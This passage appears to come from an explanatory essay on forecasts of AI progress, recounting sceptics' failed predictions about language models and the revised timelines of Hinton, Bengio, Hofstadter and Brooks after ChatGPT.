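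Recent sceptics have often given examples of things language models cannot do, and later models could soon do several of them. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. ChatGPT could answer such questions about a year later. In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time, and it had given a date. He took this as a sign that it had no idea what it was talking about. Later models usually answer that the bridge has never been to Egypt.

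In December 2022, Gary Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up fluently and reason unreliably. OpenAI released the model three months later, and it did both. Marcus had also offered that year to bet $100,000 that AI would fail at least three of five tasks by the end of 2029. The bet is still open, and one of the tasks is to read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.

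Sceptics who say that a model can't answer a particular question risk being proved wrong by the next model, which only has to answer that question correctly and may have been trained on text about it. Predicting that models will keep making mistakes of some kind is much safer, but less useful for judging when machines will match human language.

### Changes of mind after ChatGPT

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the methods used to train neural networks, announced the best-known change of mind. In March he told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. In May, after leaving Google, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or more. A few days later he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

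His main reason was a comparison of brains with language models. He had long assumed that models would improve by becoming more like brains, but he now suspected that the models already had a better way of learning, since they seemed to contain far more knowledge than any one person despite having perhaps a hundredth as many connections. Many copies of a model can also learn from different data and then share everything they have learned, which people cannot do.

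Hinton's midpoint fell sharply, from about 40 years to about 12. But he described his old view only after he had given it up, and his descriptions varied slightly, so a revision rate would mean little. His dates have also been wrong before. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still training them ten years later.

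Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. Douglas Hofstadter also changed his mind that summer. He said he had thought machines as intelligent as people were too distant to worry about, but now feared they would soon eclipse humans, though he gave no dates. He had believed that a network that only passes signals forward, without loops, could not think deeply, and the new models had shaken that belief.

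On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed each January since. He wrote that a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog would not appear before 2048, and that one with a six-year-old's understanding of people would not appear before 2050. When ChatGPT came out, he kept both dates and told his readers to calm down. He argued that people see a machine do one thing well and assume it has the general competence a person would need to do it. His predictions were mainly about what robots would do, so a machine that chats well is only weak evidence against them.
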